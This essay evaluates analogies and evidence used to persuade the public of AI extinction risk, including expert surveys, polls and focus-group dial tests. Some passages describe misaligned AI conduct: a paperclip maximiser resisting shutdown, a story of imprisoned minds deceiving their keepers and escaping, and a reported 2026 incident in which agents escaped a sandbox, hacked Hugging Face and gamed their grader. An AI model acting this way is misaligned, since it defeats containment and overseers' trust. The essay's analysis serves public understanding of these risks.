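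Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does reach step 4. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. It resists shutdown because it can't make paperclips while it is off. The paperclips stand for any goal that leaves people out, and they are deliberately absurd so that listeners won't look for malice.

Because the scenario is absurd, listeners may also conclude that disaster requires an idiotic instruction. No company plans to give an AI one limitless goal, and language models learn from text full of competing human concerns. Few listeners will notice that the thought experiment also assumes the AI values every paperclip equally. Such an AI will prefer a 1% chance of 10³⁰ paperclips to a certain 10²⁰, because the gamble yields 10²⁸ on average, so it may gamble on taking over the world. An AI that cares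 less and less about each extra paperclip might choose the certain 10²⁰ instead.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book critically, relies on this kind of possibility. As Bensinger reports it, MacAskill thinks people could plausibly be fine even with a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, provided that it dislikes risk and keeps its promises. MacAskill's answer to the worry that people may be unable to make deals with such an AI is that they should make sure they can. Bensinger would rather conclude that they shouldn't build it. MacAskill is right that the story leaves out this possibility, but bringing it about would require developers to control an AI's attitude to risk and its honesty, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

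### Evolution and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares replace the story of the foolish wish with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans by a single measure, how many copies of their genes they left. Humans came to like sugar, sex and company because these led to offspring in the conditions of the time, but they later invented contraception. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay written long before modern chatbots, Yudkowsky asks why evolution would make brains that invent condoms, since agents who cared only about copying their genes would have no use for birth control.

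Natural selection corresponds to training, gene copies to the score, and hunger and lust to the goals that training leaves behind. The modern world corresponds to the AI's situation once it is capable enough to change its surroundings, and contraception to some invention that satisfies its drives without giving its makers what they wanted. The book also has a food version, which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summarises as the human craving for ice cream and Doritos. Lawfare also reports the book's argument for expecting an AI to have drives, which is that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". For example, any good chess engine protects its queen because doing so helps it win.

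An obvious objection is that plenty of people want children. *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the book's online supplement, replies that people compete far harder for promotions than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. The supplement then describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually want it for their children, although it would end the genetic line. Few people would accept the harsher bargain in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, in which you die now and something uses your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible.

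These examples show convincingly that people don't value gene copies for their own sake, but not that evolution has failed to spread human genes, since there are more than eight billion humans. Yudkowsky and Soares point to falling birth rates and argue that the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes will widen as technology offers more ways to satisfy desires directly. So the failure in their analogy is mostly in the future, like the one they fear from AI.

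A deeper objection is that evolution never had a fixed target. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that the traits evolution favours keep changing with circumstances. Someone training an AI to classify pictures would reward the same thing throughout, so the AI should be much more likely to do what its training selected for than humans are to do what evolution selected for.

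MacAskill adds that AI developers are trying to make models that keep pursuing the intended goals in new situations, whereas evolution wasn't trying to make creatures that would keep maximising the spread of their genes in new surroundings. Developers can watch a model in many situations, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape one mind in detail, inspect its internals to some extent, and train against a desire for power that evolution often rewarded. A reader of the book noted on a forum that early humans couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness, because people took about 200,000 years to come up with the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn from a great deal of text about kindness before anyone trains them to be kind.

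MacAskill still thinks evolution is a fine way to give a layperson the gist of training and to show that a trained system may not do what you want in new conditions, but he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. Its defenders partly agree. One wrote on a forum that the book uses evolution only to establish that the link between training and goals is complicated. The rest of the case depends on further claims that the condom example doesn't convey: that some complications are hard to spot, that some are hard to patch, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs.

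Bensinger restates the argument without referring to evolution. Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that happen to balance out at success. Today's models show conflicting and strange drives, even though companies try hard to make them normal. The companies' repairs tend to hide a problem without reaching its cause, so a model that behaves well in one language may misbehave in Portuguese. This version is better evidence because all of it concerns AI, and it is easier to test. If repairs like the ones Leike reports keep working in situations that nobody trained for, Bensinger's claim about repairs gets weaker. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that the book barely justifies the step from evolution's odd results to the claim that AI will end up with alien preferences however people train it.

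Some of the differences between evolution and training are reasons for concern. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also in the supplement, love and friendship arose because of particular features of human evolution, such as living in hunter-gatherer groups and needing mates. Gradient descent has no similar features. It trains AIs to imitate human text and solve artificial problems. So if someone argues that AI won't be greedy because it isn't like an evolved creature, the same reasoning casts doubt on whether it would be kind.

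Dog breeding is a natural counter-analogy to the evolution story, since breeders choose what they want and mostly get friendly dogs. One defender of the evolution story replies that breeding leaves out the final change of circumstances, because dogs never acquire the power to remake the world, while humans did. Researchers have no convincing way to test how an AI would behave with that much power, just as they couldn't convince a human test subject that they were really offering the throne of the galaxy.

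Some people also use evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Human abilities expanded in a somewhat similar way. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes that expansion to culture, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. Culture tapped a huge unused source of progress, and the essay finds none of comparable size in AI research, where each leading model already uses far more computation than the last. A communicator can drop this use of evolution and keep the point about contraception.

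### How much does training leave open?

A lay summary of the book's case uses shapes to illustrate step 3. People draw one shape, which stands for the tests an AI has to pass. The AI is another, more complicated shape, and a great many different shapes would pass the tests equally well. Most look nothing like what the programmers had in mind. The book similarly suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that "if you tried it twice, you'd get different results each time".

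One critic objected on a forum that counting the possible shapes is misleading, because training doesn't pick among them at random. The critic nonetheless thinks it quite probable that everyone dies, and had donated $1,000 to MIRI and given copies of the book to two mathematics professors.

In the two-weight network from the previous section, any two weights that sum to 1.5 fit the training data perfectly, so there are infinitely many solutions. One is 100 and −98.5, which would predict 200 on the new inputs 2 and 0. But training from small starting weights always finds nearly the same solution, because it changes both weights by equal amounts. Weights that start at 0.01 and 0.02 end at 0.745 and 0.755, and the prediction is 1.49. Swapping the starting weights makes it 1.51.

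The critic argues that something similar happens in large networks. Many different settings of the weights produce the same simple behaviour, whereas complicated behaviour needs a more exact setting, so gradient descent is more likely to arrive at simple behaviour. One piece of evidence is that in 2018 Draxler and colleagues could move gradually from one trained network's weights to another's while the error stayed low throughout. Another is that in 2022 Moschella and colleagues found that separately trained models represent things so similarly that one can use another's representations without extra training. The critic also asks why companies can shape chatbots with written principles at all, if the results of training are so unpredictable.

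A MIRI staff member replied that a preference for simplicity doesn't make the result safe, because nobody knows what the simplest behaviour consistent with the training data would be. The small network also supports this. If its designers had wanted the answer 2 on the new inputs, they would have got about 1.5 every time, which is predictable but wrong. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers often rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people find unintuitive, so the classifiers had learned something true about the data that their makers hadn't noticed.

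The critic accepts much of this. A model that mostly imitates human writing is fairly safe for the same reason that the writing is. The risk of rewarding the wrong thing grows as companies rely more on rewarding AIs for results, and on AIs that train other AIs too fast for people to check. That danger is closer to the Midas framing than to the many-shapes framing. It also calls for different precautions, because developers can study rewards and data in advance if training has regular effects, but can't do much if its outcome is a lottery.

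So the illustration with the shapes overstates how random training is. But no one in the exchange claimed to know what data would reliably give a superintelligence good goals. A communicator could make that point without suggesting that training might produce any possible mind.

### The tiger cub

In a 2025 television interview, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub. He said you should worry unless you can be sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up. The cub is present AI, its growth is increasing capability, and its cuteness is the good behaviour that users see now.

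This framing is unusual in combining goals with power. It can also be used to respond to people who find their chatbot friendly. Bensinger makes the same point without the animal comparison. He says a weak AI can behave well enough to keep its customers even if it isn't aligned in the way a superintelligence would have to be.

Like MIRI's tiger, though, the cub analogy assumes a dangerous drive. Everybody knows that a tiger cub becomes a tiger, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. AI could turn out more like a kitten, which is also small and charming but grows into a house cat. Models also don't grow up on their own. Companies train each new one and decide whether to release it, so people can stop at any size they like, at least if competitors let them.

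The best reply relies on the words "unless you can be sure". Someone who finds an unfamiliar cub doesn't need to prove it is a tiger before asking what it is. The framing is therefore a reasonable case for caution, but it doesn't show how likely the animal is to be dangerous.

### Apes and chess masters

Russell's "gorilla problem" is the best-known framing about power. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans do, because humans are more intelligent. People who build something more intelligent than themselves may end up in the gorillas' position.

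Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who have written short summaries of many arguments about AI risk, use orangutans in their version. They observe that an orangutan uses a stick to control juice while humans control the orangutan, and ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* ("Yud" is Yudkowsky) criticises this wording for being so compressed that it sounds as if aliens wrote it. It also says that the juice is a distraction and that hardly anyone outside a small circle uses "control" in that way. The essay recommends using chimpanzees, which are less exotic and more closely related to humans, and asking whether they are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

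That is clearer, but a commenter pointed out that it loses an advantage of the question about inventing humans, which directly prompts the thought that people are now inventing something that could be to humans what humans are to apes. Another commenter expected many listeners to answer that orangutans can't invent humans and to stop there. A third agreed with those listeners and thought that how humans evolved from other apes provides no evidence about AI. It is close to worthless as evidence about AI's goals, but it is better evidence for the narrower claim that a stronger species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one.

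*The Selfish Machine* objects to the gorilla comparison because humans and gorillas are both products of natural selection, which rewards organisms that get rid of their rivals. Intelligence alone doesn't determine what an agent wants, so an AI with a different origin would need some other reason to want to dominate anyone. In a scholarly paper of nearly the same title, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich consider one possible reason, proposed by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues that AI systems will themselves go through natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources.

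Most of the damage humans do to apes has nothing to do with rivalry. People clear the forests where orangutans live because they want timber and farmland. An AI with no urge to dominate could do similar harm if it needed the same land, energy or materials as people to achieve its goals. This still assumes that the AI has goals on that scale, which the comparison with apes can't establish.

Humans also protect some apes, because a few people care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the hope that AIs might likewise care a little about humans and keep some of them on a small preserve, while using nearly everything else for something pointless. They expect a far worse outcome, and say that relying on this hope would be a very bad plan even if it worked.

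When listeners ask how an AI would defeat humanity, Yudkowsky compares the conflict to a game against a chess master. You can predict that you will lose but not which moves will beat you, because to predict them you would have to play as well as the master.

The Elo rating system quantifies the prediction for chess. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and 800 gives 0.99. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics. The framing is therefore right that someone can be confident of a result without knowing the method, and that "I can't think how it would win" is a poor reason to feel safe.

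But the formula relies on players' records of past games, and no AI has a record of contests against humanity. Chess also gives both sides the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts with only a king and pawns will lose to a decent amateur with a full set, and humanity starts with nearly all the resources, including the power stations and the army. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about self-play applies too, since an AI can't practise conquering the world. And a chess opponent is by definition trying to beat you, whereas sceptics dispute that an AI would be.

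The reply to the objection that a chess master can lose if he starts with too few pieces is that people are giving AI some of theirs. Each time a company lets an AI run its computers or spend its money, the AI starts from a better position. How much help an AI would need is an open question that we can't settle with the chess analogy.

### Fast aliens and a country of geniuses

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a superintelligence as an entire alien civilisation, initially confined to computers, that thinks millions of times faster than humans. People tend to picture one very clever individual in a box instead. At a million times human speed, the civilisation's members would experience a year in about half a minute of our time, and would perceive humans roughly as we perceive plants.

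Yudkowsky had told the story at length years before in *That Alien Message*, where humans take the part of the AI. They live in a world where the average IQ is 140, and one day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second. After about a month and a half, the humans have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture, the first frame of something like a film. The next frame arrives ten years later. By studying each frame for a decade, they work out the physics of another universe, where slow and rather stupid beings with tentacles are running the humans' universe as a simulation and trying to teach them the word "rock".

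The humans hide how clever they are. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, break into computers, and persuade an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive by post. The vials contain the beginnings of tiny machines that the humans control. The escape takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

The humans stand for the AI, the aliens for its makers, and the flickering stars for its training data and its conversations with users. The listener sides with the imprisoned humans, and so finds it natural that an AI locked in a computer might deceive its keepers. This framing makes step 4 easier to imagine from the AI's point of view than any other common framing does.

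The story has serious problems as a forecast. Half a billion years in three days is a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one, far more than even the millions in *Time*. A critic on a forum noted that the humans also have a whole universe to compute and experiment in, whereas an AI has only the machines that people give it. The critic found it ridiculous that anyone could deduce how a creature reproduces from a film of it touching a rock, because too many explanations would fit. The aliens have also never done this before, whereas real developers will have met many weaker AIs first, some of which will have misbehaved. A better opening message than "rock" would therefore be a warning that the senders are watching.

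Yudkowsky draws a narrower moral in the story itself, that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He was answering people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of information. He agrees that there is, but replies that a supernova's power output is also limited, and a flame-retardant suit still won't protect you from one. That answers their objection well, but it doesn't show how close to the limit a real AI would come, or how fast. Another commenter on the same forum thought the story was a poor analogy for AI risk but a fairly reasonable way to see why a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be a problem, which seems about right.

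Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is far more modest. He describes roughly 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, thinking about ten times as fast as ordinary humans. That comes to about 500 million years of expert thought per year, but people can still imagine negotiating with a country or spying on it. He first used the phrase in an optimistic essay about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. He was more worried in his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which opens with a film scene in which a scientist says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself.

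The phrase supports step 1 and part of step 4, since it gives a sense of scale. It doesn't address step 3, because a country might be an ally and its geniuses might be decent people. Copies of a single model could also all have the same fault, whereas real citizens disagree with one another and inform on conspirators. Geniuses who think ten times faster still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, so their output won't speed up as much as their thinking.

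A listener who, like MacAskill, expects people and weaker AIs to work together to control each stronger AI may find Amodei's country of fifty million geniuses about the right size to plan for. One forum critic finds that size suspicious, arguing that it makes a good film plot because humanity could plausibly cope with fifty million geniuses. Humanity would be negligible, the critic says, beside fifty trillion who think ten thousand times faster than people. The critic asks why the contest should happen just when the two sides are evenly matched, rather than earlier, when it would be easy, or later, when it would be hopeless. Amodei's defenders can answer that he is describing one stage that he expects soon, and that people might prepare for a threat they can picture.

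### The population and the strawberry

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how an AI no more intelligent than a person could still become powerful. It could earn money by doing human-level work, then buy or rent more hardware to run more copies of itself. Before long there might be a "population" of billions.

If each copy of an AI earns twice its hardware's monthly rent, and all the earnings are spent on renting hardware, the number of copies doubles every month. After thirty months, one copy has become 2³⁰, or slightly more than a billion. Listeners who understand wages and rent can easily follow this arithmetic without the concept of superintelligence.

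The doubling would slow down, because a billion new workers would drive down the pay for the jobs they do and drive up the rent on chips. A company would also own the copies' earnings, and it could stop renting. The best reply is that the company would have every reason to continue as long as each copy brought in more than it cost. The copies could multiply without escaping, and they could become very numerous long before the doubling stopped. Whether they would ever act together against people depends on their goals, which the framing again doesn't cover.

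Researchers who had been testing vivid stories about AI harms recommended this kind of explanation over one of Yudkowsky's, in which he imagines asking an AI for a second strawberry identical to the first down to the cellular level. They thought readers would struggle to see why such a request is dangerous.

They have a point, because the danger takes several steps to explain. Nobody knows how to build a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that could do it would have to invent powerful new technology. The task is small and has a clear end, but people might not be able to get such a capable system to make one strawberry and then stop, without doing anything drastic along the way. A listener who hasn't yet accepted that AI might have its own goals won't see why the request is dangerous.

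A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had used the strawberry deep into a conversation to illustrate how difficult a technical problem is, not to make anyone worried. One of the researchers agreed that this was a good observation. The commenter supported vivid communication if it is technically valid and gives people correct intuitions, but thought making people concerned was a poor goal unless they also understood something true. Karnofsky's population example explains how AI could gain power, and a stranger can follow it in a minute. The strawberry example concerns whether anyone could control a system that already has such power, so it is of little use to people who haven't yet reached that question.

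## Do expert warnings and real incidents make the risk believable?

A listener can follow Karnofsky's arithmetic about multiplying AI workers and still assume that no serious person worries about it. Communicators therefore also report that experts are afraid, or that something has already gone wrong, and let the listener conclude that the danger is real without explaining how AI works. Most people judge most risks this way, as when they avoid asbestos without knowing what it does to the lungs.

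### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a "global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists notable signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

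CAIS kept the statement short on purpose. In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), it explained that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. A sentence that gives no reasons and proposes no law is also easier to sign, since a professor who wants a slowdown and an executive who is racing ahead can both agree with it. Dan Hendrycks, CAIS's director, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The public learns only the stakes from the sentence, because it contains none of the five steps of the full argument.

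Hendrycks mentioned pandemics because most people weren't thinking about them before COVID, and he wanted institutions for AI in place early. He mentioned nuclear war because countries have cooperated to reduce its risk, and he thought AI needed the same effort. But a listener can easily hear the comparison as a claim about the size of the risk. CAIS encouraged this reading with a press release headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

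A few days later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. But an estimated 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median respondent said 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. An earlier survey by the same organisation offered verbal options instead of percentages, and 66% picked "not at all likely". The answers depend so much on the form of the question that no single figure deserves much weight.

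Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 people who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one. Of these, 36% said other priorities were more important, often mentioning climate change, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. The doubts about extinction are consistent with *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which draws on tests that rank extinction against other harms and argues that talking directly about extinction won't build a public movement.

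Many who cited other priorities were objecting to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Someone can reject the ranking and still want governments to act on AI, so the comparison may have reduced agreement with the CAIS statement without making anyone less worried. Rethink Priorities raises this possibility but says it can't tell from its data whether this happened.

Only 8.8% of those who disagreed said that AI would remain under human control, often because they thought it does what people program it to do. The phrase "grown, not written" corrects this belief. But if people's stated reasons are their real ones, even a perfect explanation of training would answer only this group's objection. Four times as many thought other problems mattered more, and people can't judge whether AI matters more than the climate from knowing how a neural network works. The sample was small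 and unweighted, and people are often wrong about why they believe things, but the gap is large.

The people who said "not yet" are different, because later events can address their doubts. One of them argued in 2023 that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably.

### The plane and its engineers

Two months before the CAIS statement, the historian Yuval Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology made a more vivid appeal to expert opinion in the *New York Times*. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) asks readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. The essay then cites a 2022 survey of more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". According to the essay, half of them gave at least a 10%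 chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. The survey asked about catastrophe in three ways and gave each question to a different number of people.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median |
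|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of AI that beats people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 559 | 5% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% |

On the first question, 48% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more, which is close to the essay's "half". On the third, the median was 10%, so half did too. But the essay's wording matches the second question, where the median was 5%, so fewer than half gave 10% or more. Harari and colleagues therefore combined the number from one question with the wording of another. Also, no question had 700 answers.

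The answers are also inconsistent. One group gave extinction from losing control of AI a higher probability than the other group gave extinction from AI in general, which includes loss of control. AI Impacts suggests that the two random groups may have differed, or that a specific story feels more plausible than a general one. The image leaves out the 25% of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

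The word "engineers" is also a problem, because the people surveyed had written conference papers, and many had no part in building the leading systems. Passengers would assume that an aircraft engineer who talks about crashes has studied them, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. More careful advocates now stay closer to the wording of the survey question. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the 48% figure with the words "extremely bad", though it still applies the figure to all 738 people.

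Still, people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, or even a 1% chance.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) raises the more serious objection that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, while the estimates about AI are "just made-up numbers". An engineer who estimates a 10% risk can support it with tests. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts part of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She still defends asking, because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI was worried, and the surveys show that this is false. She also argues that governments already act on guesses about the future when they rush or restrict a technology, and that those guesses usually come from people who know less.

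Grace also doubts that worried researchers inflated the results by replying more often. The 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, and the respondents who had thought least about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that a worried minority didn't produce the overall median. Respondents who had thought more about the risks do seem to have given higher estimates. That may be because thinking about the subject makes researchers more worried, or because worried researchers think about it more.

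The image also leaves out what passengers get in return. Someone who skips a flight misses a trip, whereas Harari and colleagues themselves say AI could help defeat cancer. A very ill patient may reasonably accept an operation with a 10% chance of death. But the patient gets to choose, and Harari and colleagues object that companies are racing to put all of humanity on board.

What Harari and colleagues wrote in early 2023 had become roughly true of researchers by the end of 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, covers the latest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI had risen from 5% to 10%. Across the three wordings of that question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at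 least 10%. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies, who best fit the description of engineers who built the plane, are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less.

A later version of the image is less careful. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) asks readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day, and says that Australians currently face this level of risk from AI, according to expert forecasters. But people could count daily crashes, whereas the forecasters were estimating something that may never happen. His survey finding that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards is still useful.

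### Executives in July, an incident in August

Polls about the CAIS statement show how many people agree with a warning, but not whether it persuaded them. A dial test gives slightly better evidence of persuasion. Participants turn a dial or move a slider to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Researchers average the readings second by second to see which lines win over or put off the audience. When the test is part of a focus group, a moderator then asks people to explain their reactions.

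Engagious, a research firm, ran two rounds of these tests on AI risk in the summer of 2026, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. It recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four parts that it found compelling to all of them:

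1. Present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause catastrophe or control others, or AI threatens people all by itself.
4. Government remedies, including federal testing, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on AI chips.

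In July, the first script lacked the second part. It argued instead that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that listeners doubt the judgement or sincerity of an executive who says his product may kill everyone but keeps building it.

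In August Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the incident and reported "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. The firm had expected that talking about present harms first would earn enough trust to bring up the risk of catastrophe. It concluded that listeners also needed an example that had really happened.

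This is the most direct evidence on whether an incident works better than a famous name, but it is weak. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't give the number of participants. It didn't randomly assign people to scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade. The August script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better, and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. That admission alone might have made sceptics more receptive. The topline gives no dial scores, so "sizable" is the firm's own judgement.

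A proper experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two otherwise identical scripts, one citing the executives' warnings and the other describing the incident, and ask both groups the same questions a month later.

Some of Engagious's findings don't depend on comparing the rounds. In July, participants supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So people didn't need to find catastrophe believable to support those rules, at least in the room. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation", and some conservative men feared nothing would bind China. Some liberals doubted companies would obey. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

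### What the agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to contain them. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Neither company knew about the break-in at first, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

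OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August and invited outsiders to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did so with two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and agreed in advance on seven questions to answer. OpenAI could remove passages from their report, but the investigators stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

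*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article from SMARTmania, reports findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The break-in was part of the agents' larger effort to work out how the program that graded their test would judge them.

The message that Engagious tested was accurate about the escape and the hacking, though it understated the scale by mentioning only one model. Its weak point is the word "deception". SMARTmania describes the agents as hoping to outwit the test, which means they were trying to get a better grade. A listener who hears that an AI escaped and deceived people will probably imagine that it wanted freedom or power. The August participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in both of which machines kill people to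 protect themselves. Communicators who use the story now can include the investigators' account of the motive, which Engagious couldn't do because its last session took place six days before the investigators published.

A sceptic can point out that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, that they hacked the wrong target, and that wanting a good test score is very different from wanting to rule the world. Someone who accepts the full argument will find the petty motive alarming, because several hundred agents breaking into a company for a test score looks like a small case of instrumental convergence.

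The incident is good evidence for a small version of step 3, since the agents pursued something their makers hadn't intended. It also shows that a leading company can fail to contain its own systems. It is much weaker evidence for step 4, because breaking out of a test doesn't show that the agents could defeat people who know about the breakout and are trying to stop it.

Journalists who retell the story can also give readers the wrong explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) introduces the incident by saying that AI programs follow goals set by humans, then describes 700 agents hacking "a rival company to solve a problem". A reader could come away more worried but just as sure that people write an AI's goals.

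### Did the alarm last?

In September, new warnings came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Like the plane essay, the Los Angeles Times' summary merged two experts' claims into one that neither had made. It gave Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, which is several years earlier than Hubinger's.

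Other insiders agreed with them. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that Palisade admits they aren't representative. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

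An employee who resigns can't be advertising a product, so warnings like Coxon's avoid one objection to the executives' warnings, but Giansiracusa's objection still applies. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that scientific claims have to be possible to disprove, and that the doomsday forecasts lack the details needed to do so. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, supplies some of those details for one scenario, an AI-designed virus. He says that making a working virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, so a design from an AI would most likely fail.

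Most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, according to a September Politico poll reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the unimpressed conservatives in July, unless the incident and the resignation had since changed minds. But most Americans may already have believed that AI could destroy humanity. In October 2025, well before the incident, 53% told YouGov that this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

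Other polls from the autumn used different questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. People can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely, so the rise from 53% to 73% doesn't show that fear has grown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

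Reuters and Ipsos did repeat a question, and the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. That poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August one was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference. Even if the rise was real, the investigators' report and Coxon's resignation both fell between the polls, so nobody can say which of them caused it.

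*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. The result is consistent with lasting alarm, but it doesn't show whether the Hugging Face story still persuades the people who heard it in August, or whether it would work as well on a new audience. Most of Engagious's participants were hearing the story for the first time. But by 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, and many of them will have also heard about the agents and already formed an opinion.

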